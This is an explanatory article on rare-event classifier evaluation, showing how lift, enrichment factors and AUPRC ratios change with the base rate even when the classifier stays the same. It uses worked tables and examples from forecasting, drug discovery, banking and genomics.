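# Why precision relative to random guessing misleads when rare-event datasets have different base rates

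## What does it mean to compare precision with random guessing?

Rare-event prediction means finding the few cases in a large set where an uncommon event occurs or will occur. For example, a weather service may want to identify the districts where a tornado will touch down. A chemist may want to find the few molecules in a large library that bind to a given protein, and a bank may want to know which clients are about to move their savings elsewhere. Each of them needs a binary classifier, which flags the cases where it predicts the event. The classifier can be a neural network, a simple formula or a human forecaster.

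People often grade a rare-event classifier by dividing its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, by the precision of random guessing. The result is a figure such as "twelve times better than chance". This ratio has different names in different fields, but every version is calculated from the same few counts.

### One table of counts

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 cases. The event occurs in 100 of them, the positives, and does not occur in the other 9,900, the negatives. A classifier flags 300 cases, of which 60 are positives. These numbers settle everything else in what statisticians call a confusion table:

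| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Negatives | 240 | 9,660 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Five quantities follow from it by division.

- The base rate, or prevalence, written π, is the share of positives among all cases: 100/10,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positives: 60/300 = 20%. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.
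- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of positives that the classifier flags: 60/100 = 60%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the classifier flags: 240/9,900 = 2.4%.
- The flagged fraction, written q, is the share of all cases that the classifier flags: 300/10,000 = 3%.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, adds another measure, the likelihood ratio (LR), which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here the LR is about 24.8.

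TPR is calculated only from the positives and FPR only from the negatives. Precision depends on both groups, so it can look much worse than either rate. The 240 false alarms are a small part of the 9,900 negatives, yet they outnumber the 60 hits four to one. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) states that precision collapses for rare events unless the model cuts false positives drastically, even where accuracy and recall look good. It also lists the harms of false alarms: wasted interventions, overloaded staff, and real events that people ignore because they no longer trust the alarm.

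### What a random classifier achieves

Now replace the classifier with a lottery that flags 3% of cases without looking at them. On average it flags 3 of the 100 positives and 297 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision is 3/300, or 1%. A lottery that flags half of all cases gets 50 positives and 4,950 negatives, which is 1% again. Flagging everything gives 100 out of 10,000. In general, with m positives among N cases, the lottery expects qm hits and q(N − m) false alarms, and

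qm / (qm + q(N − m)) = m/N = π.

If a classifier flags a random fraction q of cases, its true positive rate and false positive rate both equal q. Its precision equals the base rate whatever the value of q, because q cancels when true positives are divided by all flagged cases.

That calculation divides one average by another, which is not quite the same as averaging the precision itself. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) calculates the expected precision directly. If all N cases are shuffled and the first i are flagged, each place in the list holds a positive with probability m/N. Precision among the first i places is the average of i yes-or-no variables, each with expected value m/N, so its expected value is exactly m/N. The places are not independent (a positive in first place makes one in second place slightly less likely), but the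 expected value of an average does not depend on independence.

The precision of any single set of random flags will vary around the base rate. If 300 random flags are expected to include 3 positives, about one such set in twelve would include six or more, at least twice the expected number, by luck alone.

Lift is precision divided by the base rate. The classifier in the table has a lift of 20%/1% = 20, and random guessing has an expected lift of 1. Lift also equals the TPR divided by the fraction of cases flagged. The classifier catches 60% of the positives by flagging 3% of the cases, so its lift is 60%/3% = 20. In both calculations, lift is the ratio of the 60 positives the classifier finds to the 3 that random guessing would find on average by flagging the same number of cases.

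### Why people divide

If an event occurs in one case in a thousand, random guessing has a precision of 0.1%. A classifier with a precision of 5% is therefore 50 times as precise as guessing (a lift of 50), even though 19 of every 20 flags are wrong. Someone who checks its flags will find five positives in every hundred cases, while a random search would need about 5,000 cases to find as many. This saves money for anyone who pays per case checked, but the raw precision does not show it.

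In *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024) make a version of this argument for drug discovery. Laboratory screens regularly test hundreds of thousands of random compounds, while computer screens typically select a few hundred for testing. By their estimate, a computer screen needs a lift of around 1,000 to yield as many hits as a laboratory screen.

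Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is a poor alternative for rare events. The classifier in the table is right in 97.2% of cases, but one that never flags anything is right in 99%.

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for eighteen districts, and he later reported success rates above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado the other 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. In total, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who had never studied the weather could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" all 2,803 times.

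Gilbert did not conclude that the forecasts were worthless. He calculated how many hits "random prognostication" would have produced: 100 tornado forecasts times 51 tornadoes, divided by 2,803 occasions, or about 1.8. Finley had 28. Dividing his hits by the chance hits gives a lift of about 15, the same as dividing the precision of 28% by the base rate of 1.8%. (Gilbert instead subtracted the chance hits and arrived at a score of 0.216 on a scale with a maximum of 1.) The forecasts therefore showed a good deal of skill, even though their accuracy, while high, was lower than Finley would have achieved by never forecasting a tornado. Lift expresses that skill in a single number that needs little explaining, which is a large part of why it is popular.

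### Three forms of the ratio

Finley's forecasts were yes or no. Most modern classifiers instead give each case a score and flag every case that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more cases, usually catching more positives and raising more false alarms, so each threshold has its own confusion table. Users of the ratio differ mainly in how they handle the choice of threshold.

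**Lift at one threshold.** The simplest method is to fix a threshold, such as a predicted probability of 50%, and compute lift from the resulting table, as in the calculation above.

**Lift among the top-ranked cases.** The analyst sorts the cases by score and flags a fixed share, such as the top 1%, whatever their scores. This suits people who can follow up only a limited number of cases. In *Beyond Churn*, Chopra, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a model at the Royal Bank of Canada to predict which clients will move money to another institution within 90 days. They recommend lift, along with precision and recall among the top-ranked clients, because the bank's teams have time to review only the riskiest fraction. In their test data, the top 5% of clients by score contained 78.7% of those who moved money. Dividing the TPR by the flagged fraction gives a lift of 78.7/5, or a little under 16.

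Drug researchers call this quantity the enrichment factor. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) defines it as the share of active compounds in a top fraction of the ranked list, divided by their share in the whole list. *TopU-LBVS* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the enrichment factor in the top 1% as the main score for a benchmark of 93 protein targets, each with 40 inactive "decoy" molecules for every active one. A library with this ratio might have 4,100 compounds, 100 of them active, so its top 1% would be 41 compounds. A random ranking would put one active compound in the top 1% on average, so a model that puts ten there has an enrichment factor of 10.

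Biologists use the early precision ratio to evaluate reconstructions of gene regulatory networks, the maps of which genes control which others. Each case is a possible link between genes, and the positives are the links in a reference network. Biologists take as many top-ranked links as the reference network contains, compute the precision, and divide it by the network's density. The density is the base rate, the share of possible links that are in the reference network.

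**The AUPRC ratio.** The third approach uses every threshold instead of choosing one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The area under the curve, AUPRC, summarises the whole ranking in one number between 0 and 1. A random ranking has an expected precision of π at every threshold, so its curve is, apart from sampling noise, a flat line at height π with an area of π. For example, with one positive for every ten negatives, the line sits at 0.09 (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). The AUPRC ratio divides the classifier's AUPRC by this baseline. In gene-network research, *scMultiSim*, which describes a simulator of single-cell data, uses this ratio with network density as the divisor.

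The more familiar ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over the same thresholds. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive outranks a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives a diagonal line and an area of one half. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2021) notes that, sampling noise aside, the balance of positives and negatives in the test set does not affect the ROC curve but does affect the precision-recall curve. Nobody computes an "AUROC ratio", because people divide a measure by its chance value only when that value varies between datasets.

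Analysts usually estimate AUPRC by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive's place in the ranked list. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives an average precision of exactly π, the base rate, for a random test, but it treats the ranking as continuous. In a finite list, each positive counts towards the precision at its own place, so one that lands at the very top by luck scores 100%. The exact formula that Manzhos and colleagues prove therefore gives a slightly higher expected value. For 100 positives in 10,000 cases, it is 1.09% against a base rate of 1%, a difference that hardly matters. For 10 positives in 10,000, it is about 0.19% against a base rate of 0.1%, so random guessing would on average appear nearly twice as good as chance if the base rate were used as the baseline.

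A metric's name does not always match its formula, so published figures can't be compared without checking how each was calculated. In *Symbolic Predicate-Guided Language Agents for Inverse Design of Perovskite Oxides* (2026), "lift" is precision minus the baseline, which for the table above would be 19 percentage points rather than a ratio of 20. *scPRINT*, a paper on a model for predicting gene networks, computes its "early precision ratio" as an odds ratio, which is the product of true positives and true negatives divided by the product of false positives and false negatives. For Finley's forecasts, that gives 45, three times the lift.

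### Two datasets, two base rates

Dividing precision by the base rate doesn't change the order of classifiers on a single dataset or the ratio between their scores. If 1% of 10,000 cases are positive and two classifiers have precisions of 20% and 10% on them, their lifts are 20 and 10. The same holds across two datasets with equal base rates. Zhou and colleagues replaced the hard decoys in part of their benchmark with random ones, keeping one active compound to every 40 decoys. The enrichment factor was 21.2 with random decoys and 5.5 with hard ones, and because the base rate was the same, this difference reflects a difference in precision.

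Describing precision as "times better than random" seems to put different tasks on one scale. A tornado forecaster with a lift of 15 and a drug screen with a lift of 30 look directly comparable, as if dividing by the base rate had adjusted for the difficulty of each task. Gilbert was already wary of scores that depend on how common the event is, and he rejected one measure (hits divided by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed) because it could be "larger or smaller according as the phenomena foretold are normally frequent or rare". Whether dividing by the base rate removes that dependence is a separate question.

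Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, supplies a recent case. The task is to predict, for 350 US stocks, whether a statistical test for runaway price growth will start to fire within the next 5, 10 or 20 trading days. A longer window catches more events, so the base rate rises with it:

| Window | Base rate | Average precision | AUPRC ratio | AUROC |
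|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.37% | 2.13% | 5.8 | 0.817 |
| 10 days | 0.71% | 2.17% | 3.1 | 0.619 |
| 20 days | 1.43% | 3.28% | 2.3 | 0.568 |

The model does best at 20 days by average precision, but far better at 5 days by the AUPRC ratio. Singh calls the ratio an enrichment figure and cautions that it is "not a general measure of ranking quality". The AUROC column suggests that the model ranked stocks better over the short window, so some of the ratio's fall from 5.8 to 2.3 probably reflects worse ranking over the longer one. But the event also became almost four times as common, and the two effects can't be separated using the ratio alone. Separating them requires knowing how the ratio would change with the base rate if the classifier stayed the same.

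## Why does the ratio change when the classifier does not?

Lift is the ratio of two precisions, and a change in the base rate changes them by different factors. If positives become ten times rarer, the precision of random guessing falls by a factor of ten. The classifier's precision falls by less, and if it started close to 100% it may hardly fall at all. Lift therefore rises, even though the classifier still catches the same share of positives and raises false alarms on the same share of negatives.

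### The formula for lift

Take a classifier with a fixed threshold and draw one case at random from a dataset with base rate π. The probability that the case is a positive and the classifier flags it is π·TPR. The probability that it is a negative and the classifier flags it is (1 − π)·FPR. Precision is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

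This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The base rate is the probability that a case is positive before we see the classifier's output, and precision is the probability after the classifier flags it. Doctors use the same formula to calculate the probability that a patient has a disease after a positive test. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it for medical tests, with sensitivity in place of TPR and one minus specificity in place of FPR.

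Dividing by π gives lift:

lift = TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The base rate has gone from the top of the fraction but not from the bottom. The bottom is the flagged fraction q, which may look like a property of the classifier but depends on the data as well. A classifier that flags 80% of positives and 1% of negatives will flag more cases wherever positives are more common. Dividing top and bottom by FPR leaves only the likelihood ratio and the base rate:

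lift = LR / (1 + π(LR − 1))

In the earlier table of 10,000 cases, the base rate was 1% and the classifier's LR was 24.75, so its lift is 24.75/1.2375 = 20, as before. TPR affects lift only through LR. At any given base rate, a classifier that flags 8% of positives and 0.1% of negatives has the same lift as one that flags 80% and 1%, even though the first misses 92% of the events.

The likelihood ratio (LR) contains no π. It can stay constant while lift cannot because it multiplies odds instead of probabilities, as *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains for clinical tests. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. With an LR of 80, a flag raises the odds to 80 to 9, which is a probability of 89.9%. Odds have no upper limit, so multiplying them by 80 always gives valid odds,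 whereas multiplying a probability of 10% by 80 would give 800%, which is not a valid probability.

### What follows from the formula

**Lift cannot exceed 1/π** because precision cannot exceed 100%. A classifier with no false alarms reaches this limit, which depends only on the share of positive cases in the dataset. The limit is 2 when half the cases are positive and 10 when a tenth are.

This ceiling is a problem in drug discovery. Brocidiacono and colleagues estimate that a useful computer screen needs an enrichment of around 1,000, but they point out that targets in DUD-E, a common benchmark, have an average of 61 inactive decoys for every active compound. At that ratio, even a perfect model scores only 62. Their alternative formula divides the share of active compounds above a score cutoff by the share of random compounds above it, so the result does not depend on how many of each the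 benchmark contains. For one neural network, the two formulas nearly agree when the cutoff selects the top 1% of compounds (median enrichments of 21 and 23). At the top 0.1%, where the model's enrichment is closer to the ceiling, the usual formula gives 42 and the alternative gives 77.

Two identical lifts can also mean different things if their ceilings differ. Researchers who mine shopping records use lift to measure how much more often people who buy one product also buy another than shoppers overall do. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two rules that both have a lift of 1.95, although the maximum possible lift is 2 for one and 10 for the other. The paper rescales each lift by its attainable range, giving 0.975 and 0.195. This does not solve the base-rate problem, because when the ceiling is 1/π,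 dividing lift by it gives precision again, which also depends on the base rate.

**Lift falls as the base rate rises.** For any classifier better than chance, LR is above 1, so a larger π increases the denominator. When every case is positive, lift is 1 for every classifier, because every positive prediction is correct, including a random one. Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts had an LR of about 21 and a lift of about 15. If tornadoes had struck on 20% of occasions and his LR had stayed the same, his lift would have been 4.2.

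**Lift approaches LR as the base rate approaches zero**, because the term π(LR − 1) vanishes. Williams notes that precision tends to 0 as the base rate tends to 0, unless the FPR is exactly zero, and tends to 1 as the base rate tends to 1. So the same classifier looks worse by precision and better by lift when the event is rarer.

### One classifier at four base rates

Call a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01 classifier A. Its LR is 80. In 100,000 cases, it would produce these results on average:

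| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 98.8% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 89.9% | 8.99 | 10 |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 44.7% | 44.7 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% | 74.1 | 1,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, hits fall by a factor of 500 while false alarms only double. In the top two rows, hits outnumber false alarms so heavily that losing most of the hits barely affects precision. Between those rows, the base rate falls by a factor of five but precision falls by only a tenth, so lift rises almost as much as the base rate falls. In the bottom two rows, false alarms make up most of the flags. Between these rows, precision falls by a factor of six when the base rate falls by a factor of ten, so lift rises much more slowly. At still lower base rates, precision falls almost in proportion to the base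 rate, and lift levels off just under 80.

Treating lift as a fixed property of A leads to bad predictions. Multiplying the lift of 8.99 from the 10% dataset by a base rate of 0.1% gives a predicted precision of 0.9%, about an eighth of the true figure. Multiplying the lift of 74.1 from the 0.1% dataset by a base rate of 10% gives 741%, which is impossible because precision cannot exceed 100%.

Cavaiola, Cassola and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid AI-enhanced lightning flash prediction in the medium-range forecast horizon*, published figures that show the same effect in a real forecast. As a benchmark for their own model, they scored the lightning forecasts of HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each case was a three-hour window at one point on a grid over Italy, and in 2019 lightning struck in 1.2% of them. They scored the forecasts on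 this full set and on a balanced set, made by randomly discarding cases without lightning until about half of the remaining cases had lightning. For forecasts up to a day ahead, recall was 72% on both sets, but precision was 11% on the full set and 92% on the balanced one. Lift was therefore about 9 on the full set and 1.8 on the balanced one, even though the forecasts were the same. Allowing for rounding, both precisions fit the same likelihood ratio, about 11.

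Cavaiola and colleagues derived a formula for converting precision from one base rate to another and wrote that it did not appear to be documented in the literature. Williams had published an equivalent formula in 2021, remarking that its use for predicting precision-recall curves did not seem to be well known. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues had published one in 2020, in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. The algebra is elementary, but evidently even people who evaluate classifiers professionally can be unaware of it.

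In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), Huang, Wan and Ou report a messier case, in which nobody adjusted the base rate on purpose. Their detector searches the price of S&P 500 futures for the jumps that follow major economic announcements, and an official record shows which of its detections are real. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Base rate | Share of announcements caught | Precision | Lift |
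|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.0 |
| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 82% | 68% | 91% | 1.1 |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 66% | 18.3% | 1.7 |

The detector was poor because a missing scale factor in its formula made it fire on roughly 36% of ordinary windows. Its precision on the Federal Reserve's dates was still perfect because those dates contained only real announcements. Averaging the precisions from the top two rows gives an estimate of 95.5% for the inflation dates, more than five times the true 18.3%. Using the lift from the jobs dates instead gives 11.7%, which is too low. Bayes' rule gives 17.7%, but this calculation uses the share of announcements that the detector caught on the inflation dates themselves, so it confirms the formula more than it shows that anyone could have forecast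 the result from the other two sets.

The detector caught the largest share of announcements on the Federal Reserve's dates, but lift was lowest there because it had to be 1.0 whatever the detector did.

### How a worse classifier gets the higher score

A weaker classifier, B, has the same TPR as A (0.80) but an FPR of 0.05. It raises five times as many false alarms as A, so its LR is 16.

| Base rate | Lift of A | Lift of B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
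|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 1.88 | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 8.99 | 6.40 | 89.9% | 64.0% |
| 1% | 44.7 | 13.9 | 44.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 74.1 | 15.8 | 7.4% | 1.6% |

A has the higher lift in every row, and would at any other base rate, because lift rises with LR when π is fixed. But suppose one team tests A on a dataset with 10% positives and another tests B on one with 0.1% positives. The first team reports that its classifier is 9 times better than random, and the second reports 15.8 times. A reader comparing these figures will wrongly conclude that B is much better.

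A reader who makes this mistake and uses B to look for an event with a base rate of 0.1% will get 80 hits and 4,995 false alarms in every 100,000 cases. A would have found the same 80 with 999 false alarms.

No improvement to A could have raised its lift to B's 15.8 on a dataset with 10% positives, because even a perfect classifier would have a lift of only 10 there. A's actual lift is below 15.8 on any dataset where more than about 5% of cases are positive.

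High base rates also hide differences between classifiers tested on the same dataset. At a base rate of 50%, the lifts of A and B differ by only 5%, even though B raises five times as many false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, A's lift is 4.7 times B's. Huang and colleagues make the same observation about precision, and argue that testing on a set made up almost entirely of positives gives almost no evidence about the false positive rate. Lift cannot be high on such a set, so a low lift is little evidence that a classifier is poor.

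At fixed thresholds, A stays ahead of B in precision and lift at every base rate, but this does not hold for every score built from precision. Brabec and colleagues plot the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, for two classifiers and show that their ranking reverses as the base rate changes. This can happen when one classifier has the better recall and the other has the better likelihood ratio, because changing the base rate changes precision but not recall.

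### When lift at a fixed threshold is safe to compare

People who use lift every day can reasonably defend it because it ranks classifiers on a single test set exactly as precision does. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, goes further and argues that dependence on the base rate is no reason to abandon lift. Lift measures what matters to a marketer who can call only some customers, or a committee that can interview only some candidates, while ROC curves and AUROC measure something else.

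Shmueli also tested how lift depends on the base rate, using data from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign in which 11.7% of customers accepted an offer. Shmueli trained a model and drew test samples containing 5%, 11.7% and 20% positives. Among the customers the model ranked highest, lift was greater in the samples with fewer positives. Shmueli advises anyone who expects a different base rate in use to measure lift on test samples with that base rate. This is sound advice for choosing a model for a known population, but it doesn't justify comparing published lifts from different populations, because lift in the bank experiment changed with the base rate even though the model stayed the same.

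Comparing lift across datasets is still fairly safe when the event is rare enough in both. If π·LR is far below 1, the denominator of the formula is close to 1, so lift is close to LR. For B, π·LR is 0.016 at a base rate of 0.1% and 0.0016 at 0.01%. Between these base rates, the event becomes ten times rarer, but lift rises only from 15.8 to 16.0, or just over 1%.

How low the base rate must be for lift to approximate LR depends on the classifier. Lift is within 5% of LR only when the base rate is below about 0.35% for B and below about 0.07% for A. At a base rate of 1%, which most people would call rare, B's lift is 87% of its LR and A's is only 56%. At any given base rate, then, lift understates LR more for good classifiers than for mediocre ones.

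A reader who doesn't know the likelihood ratio can check the reported precision instead, because rearranging the formulas gives

lift = LR × (1 − precision) / (1 − π)

For a rare event, the divisor 1 − π is close to 1, so lift is lower than LR by a fraction roughly equal to the precision. Lift is about 3% below LR when precision is 3%, and about 45% below when precision is 45%, as A's is at a base rate of 1%. Two lifts are therefore nearly comparable when both precisions are only a few percent.

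Epidemiologists have a similar rule for the odds ratio and the relative risk, which compare the odds and the probability of disease in two groups. *Key Measures in Epidemiology* gives an example with risks of 1% and 0.1%, where the relative risk is 10 and the odds ratio is 10.1, and says the two stay close as long as both risks are below about 10%. Lift is the relative risk of a flagged case against an average case, and LR is the corresponding odds ratio. The rule therefore applies only when both the precision and the base rate are low, so checking that the event is rare is not enough.

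Comparing lifts is also safe when the classifier with the higher lift was tested at the higher base rate. A higher base rate can only lower a classifier's lift, so that classifier must have the higher LR. For example, if A had a lift of 44.7 at a base rate of 1% and B had 15.8 at 0.1%, the reader could conclude that A is better, since testing A at 0.1% would only have widened the gap. But when the higher lift comes from the dataset with the rarer event, the classifier, the base rate or both could be responsible.

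### A high lift with mostly false alarms

Lift is stable when π·LR is far below 1. Precision is then approximately π·LR, so it is also far below 1, which means that lift is most comparable across datasets when nearly every flag is wrong.

A large ratio can be misleading on its own, as the standard example from medicine shows. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* considers a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a population of 100,000, the test flags 99 of the 100 people who have the disease and 999 of the 99,900 who do not. The lift is 90, but 91% of the people who test positive are healthy.

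Seismologists call their version of this ratio the probability gain, which is the short-term probability of an earthquake divided by its long-term average. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan and Jones, 2010) describes a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near the southern end of the San Andreas fault in March 2009, after which a California state advisory council put the probability of a major earthquake over the next several days at between 1% and 5%. This was roughly 100 to 500 times the long-term rate, yet if that estimate was right, at least 19 out of 20 such warnings would not be followed by a major earthquake. *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) says that short-term forecasts can reach gains of up to 1,000 while the probabilities rarely exceed a few percent, and that the value of such information is "by no means clear".

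A gain of 500 might justify checking emergency supplies, which takes little effort, but hardly evacuating a city. The decision to evacuate depends on the 5% precision, which nobody can calculate from the gain without knowing the base rate.

### What has to stay the same

The derivation assumes that only the base rate changes. As Brabec and colleagues state it, the positives in every dataset come from one fixed distribution and the negatives from another, and the datasets differ only in the proportions of the two. TPR and FPR are then the same in every dataset, apart from sampling noise.

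When researchers control the mix, the assumption holds and the formula works well. Cavaiola and colleagues removed negatives at random, so those they kept were no easier or harder to classify than those they removed. Williams trained a classifier on simulated data, measured its TPR and FPR on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and used the formula to predict its precision on a set with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The predictions closely matched the measured values.

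Sampling noise can still be large. Brabec and colleagues give the example of an FPR of 0.001 measured on 10,000 negatives, which is based on only ten false alarms. If chance had produced five instead, the estimated LR would have been twice as high. Strong classifiers for rare events almost necessarily have very low FPRs, so this noise affects the cases where people most want to quote a large lift.

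Outside such controlled settings, the assumption is often only approximate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, but adds that they can vary with disease prevalence because of study design and differences between populations. The detector that Huang and colleagues studied caught 90% of the announcements on the Federal Reserve's dates but only about two-thirds of those on the other dates. Its lift would have differed between the three sets even if their base rates had been equal.

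The threshold also has to stay the same. If someone flags the top 1% of cases in every dataset, the threshold changes with the base rate, and so do TPR and FPR.

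## What happens when the ratio is computed on a ranked list or a whole curve?

At a fixed threshold, lift rises towards the likelihood ratio and levels off as the event becomes rarer. Ranked lists and precision-recall curves don't use a fixed threshold. A rule such as "flag the top 1%" puts the cut-off at a different score in each dataset, and a curve covers every cut-off. These differences also affect the ratio, and some versions of it can keep rising however rare the event becomes.

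### Two ceilings for a ranked list

If an analyst flags the top fraction q of a ranked list, lift is TPR/q. TPR cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1/q. Lift also cannot exceed 1/π for any classifier, so its limit is the smaller of 1/q and 1/π.

*On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zimek, 2016) gives the maximum precision for a list of n places, and both ceilings follow from it. If the number of positives in the dataset, m, is at least n, a perfect ranking fills the list with positives and precision is 100%. If m is less than n, negatives fill the remaining places and precision cannot exceed m/n. Dividing these maximums by the base rate, m/N, gives 1/π and 1/q.

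For a list of the top 1%, the maximum lift is 10 when a tenth of cases are positive and 100 when 1% or fewer are. The Royal Bank of Canada's list of the riskiest 5% of clients could not have had a lift above 20, so its lift of almost 16 was fairly close to the best possible. When lists cover the same share of two datasets, the maximum lift is the same for both if positives make up less than that share of each.

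List length can greatly change lift. Zimek gives the example of 10 outliers (unusual cases, here the positives) among a million ordinary cases, and a method that ranks the outliers in places 11 to 20. Precision is zero in the top 10 and 50% in the top 20, so lift rises from 0 to about 50,000, the highest value possible for a list of 20.

### One ranking at four base rates

An invented ranking makes the effect of the base rate easy to calculate. Suppose that FPR = TPR² at every cut-off. Catching 10% of the positives then means false alarms on 1% of the negatives, and catching half of them means false alarms on 25%. The AUROC is 2/3, so this is a mediocre ranking, and it is equally mediocre at every base rate because the ROC curve stays the same. The three forms of the ratio nevertheless change:

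| Base rate | Lift in the top 1% | Lift in a list as long as the number of positives | AUPRC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 2.8 | 2.56 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 31 | 6.91 |

To find the lift for a list of the top fraction q, set the share of all cases above the cut-off equal to q:

π·TPR + (1 − π)·TPR² = q

Solving this quadratic equation for TPR and dividing by q gives the lift.

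In the top 1%, lift rises from 6.4 to 10.0 as the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Lift would have risen to 15.5 if the analyst had kept the threshold that selects the top 1% at a 10% base rate, where the likelihood ratio is 15.7. But with fewer positives near the top, the analyst has to lower the threshold to fill the list, which limits the increase in lift. When the base rate is far below the fraction selected, q, nearly every case on the list is a negative. The false positive rate is then close to q, and lift is close to the likelihood ratio at that point on the ROC curve, which is 10 here.

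In Shmueli's bank-marketing experiment, the base rate's effect on lift depended on the length of the list. Samples with fewer positives had higher lift near the top of the ranking, but the gap narrowed as the list grew and eventually disappeared, because a list of every customer has a lift of 1 at any base rate.

### When list length follows the number of positives

Many analysts set the length of the list to the number of positives in the dataset. Researchers in information retrieval call the resulting precision R-precision, and biologists use the same rule for the early precision ratio. The rule makes q, the fraction of cases on the list, equal to the base rate π, so a rarer event means a shorter list and a stricter cut-off. The rule can seem neutral because a perfect ranking would fill the list exactly and score 100%.

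For the invented ranking, the equation becomes

π·TPR + (1 − π)·TPR² = π

and its solutions give lifts of 2.8, 9.6 and 31 at base rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Very little of this rise comes from the mechanism that operates at a fixed threshold. The list at a base rate of 10% has a cut-off with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, so keeping that cut-off at a base rate of 0.1% would have raised lift only from 2.8 to 3.5. The rest of the rise to 31 comes from moving up the ranking to where the likelihood ratio is higher.

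The list also contains a smaller share of the positives as the base rate falls. When the list is as long as the number of positives, precision and recall are equal, because both divide the hits by that length. For the invented ranking, both fall from 28% at a base rate of 10% to 3.1% at 0.1%. At the lower base rate, the ranking has a lift of 31 but misses almost 97% of the events.

Shorter lists raise lift in real data too. Brocidiacono and colleagues used an alternative enrichment formula that does not depend on the base rate, yet the neural network's median enrichment still rose from 23 in the top 1% to 77 in the top 0.1%, and to 160 when they chose the most favourable cut-off for each target. For Vina, a popular program for predicting how molecules bind to proteins, the figures were 7.7, 12 and 32. The last figure for each program partly reflects luck, because the highest of many noisy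 values is likely to have been inflated by chance, but the increase from the top 1% to the top 0.1% does not have that problem.

How much a stricter cut-off helps depends on the shape of the ROC curve near its origin, which represents the top of the ranking. The invented ranking keeps improving towards the top, where its likelihood ratio, 1/TPR, grows without limit. Suppose instead that Classifier B from the earlier tables, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, ranks all its flagged cases above the others but orders the cases within each group at random. Shortening the list within the flagged group then does not increase the lift. A list as long as the number of positives therefore has the same lift as the fixed threshold, which rises only from 6.4 to 15.8 as the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Readers cannot tell from the lifts and base rates alone which kind of ranking produced them.

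Analysts can avoid the problem by giving every dataset the same base rate. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) does this for precision in the top p% of cases, a measure it calls difficult to compare because the value depends on the proportion of anomalies. Before scoring a detector, the analyst randomly removes anomalies from the test set until they make up p% of it. The list still has as many places as there are anomalies, but it now covers the same share of every dataset. The paper warns that the result is very noisy for small datasets and recommends averaging over several random removals.

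### The choice of candidates changes the base rate

In some fields, the base rate depends on what the analyst counts as a case. Murali Group's *Source code for BLEval.EarlyPrecision*, part of a package for testing gene-network methods, can count the possible links in two ways when it calculates the early precision ratio. It can include every ordered pair of different genes, or only pairs that start from a gene that regulates others in the reference network.

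Suppose there are 1,000 genes, 50 of them regulators, and 2,000 true links, all starting from regulators. The base rate is 0.2% if all 999,000 ordered pairs of genes count as possible links, and 4% if only the 49,950 pairs that start from a regulator count. If a method proposes links only from regulators and 10% of its top 2,000 are true, its early precision ratio is 50 with the first base rate and 2.5 with the second, even though its predictions and precision are the same.

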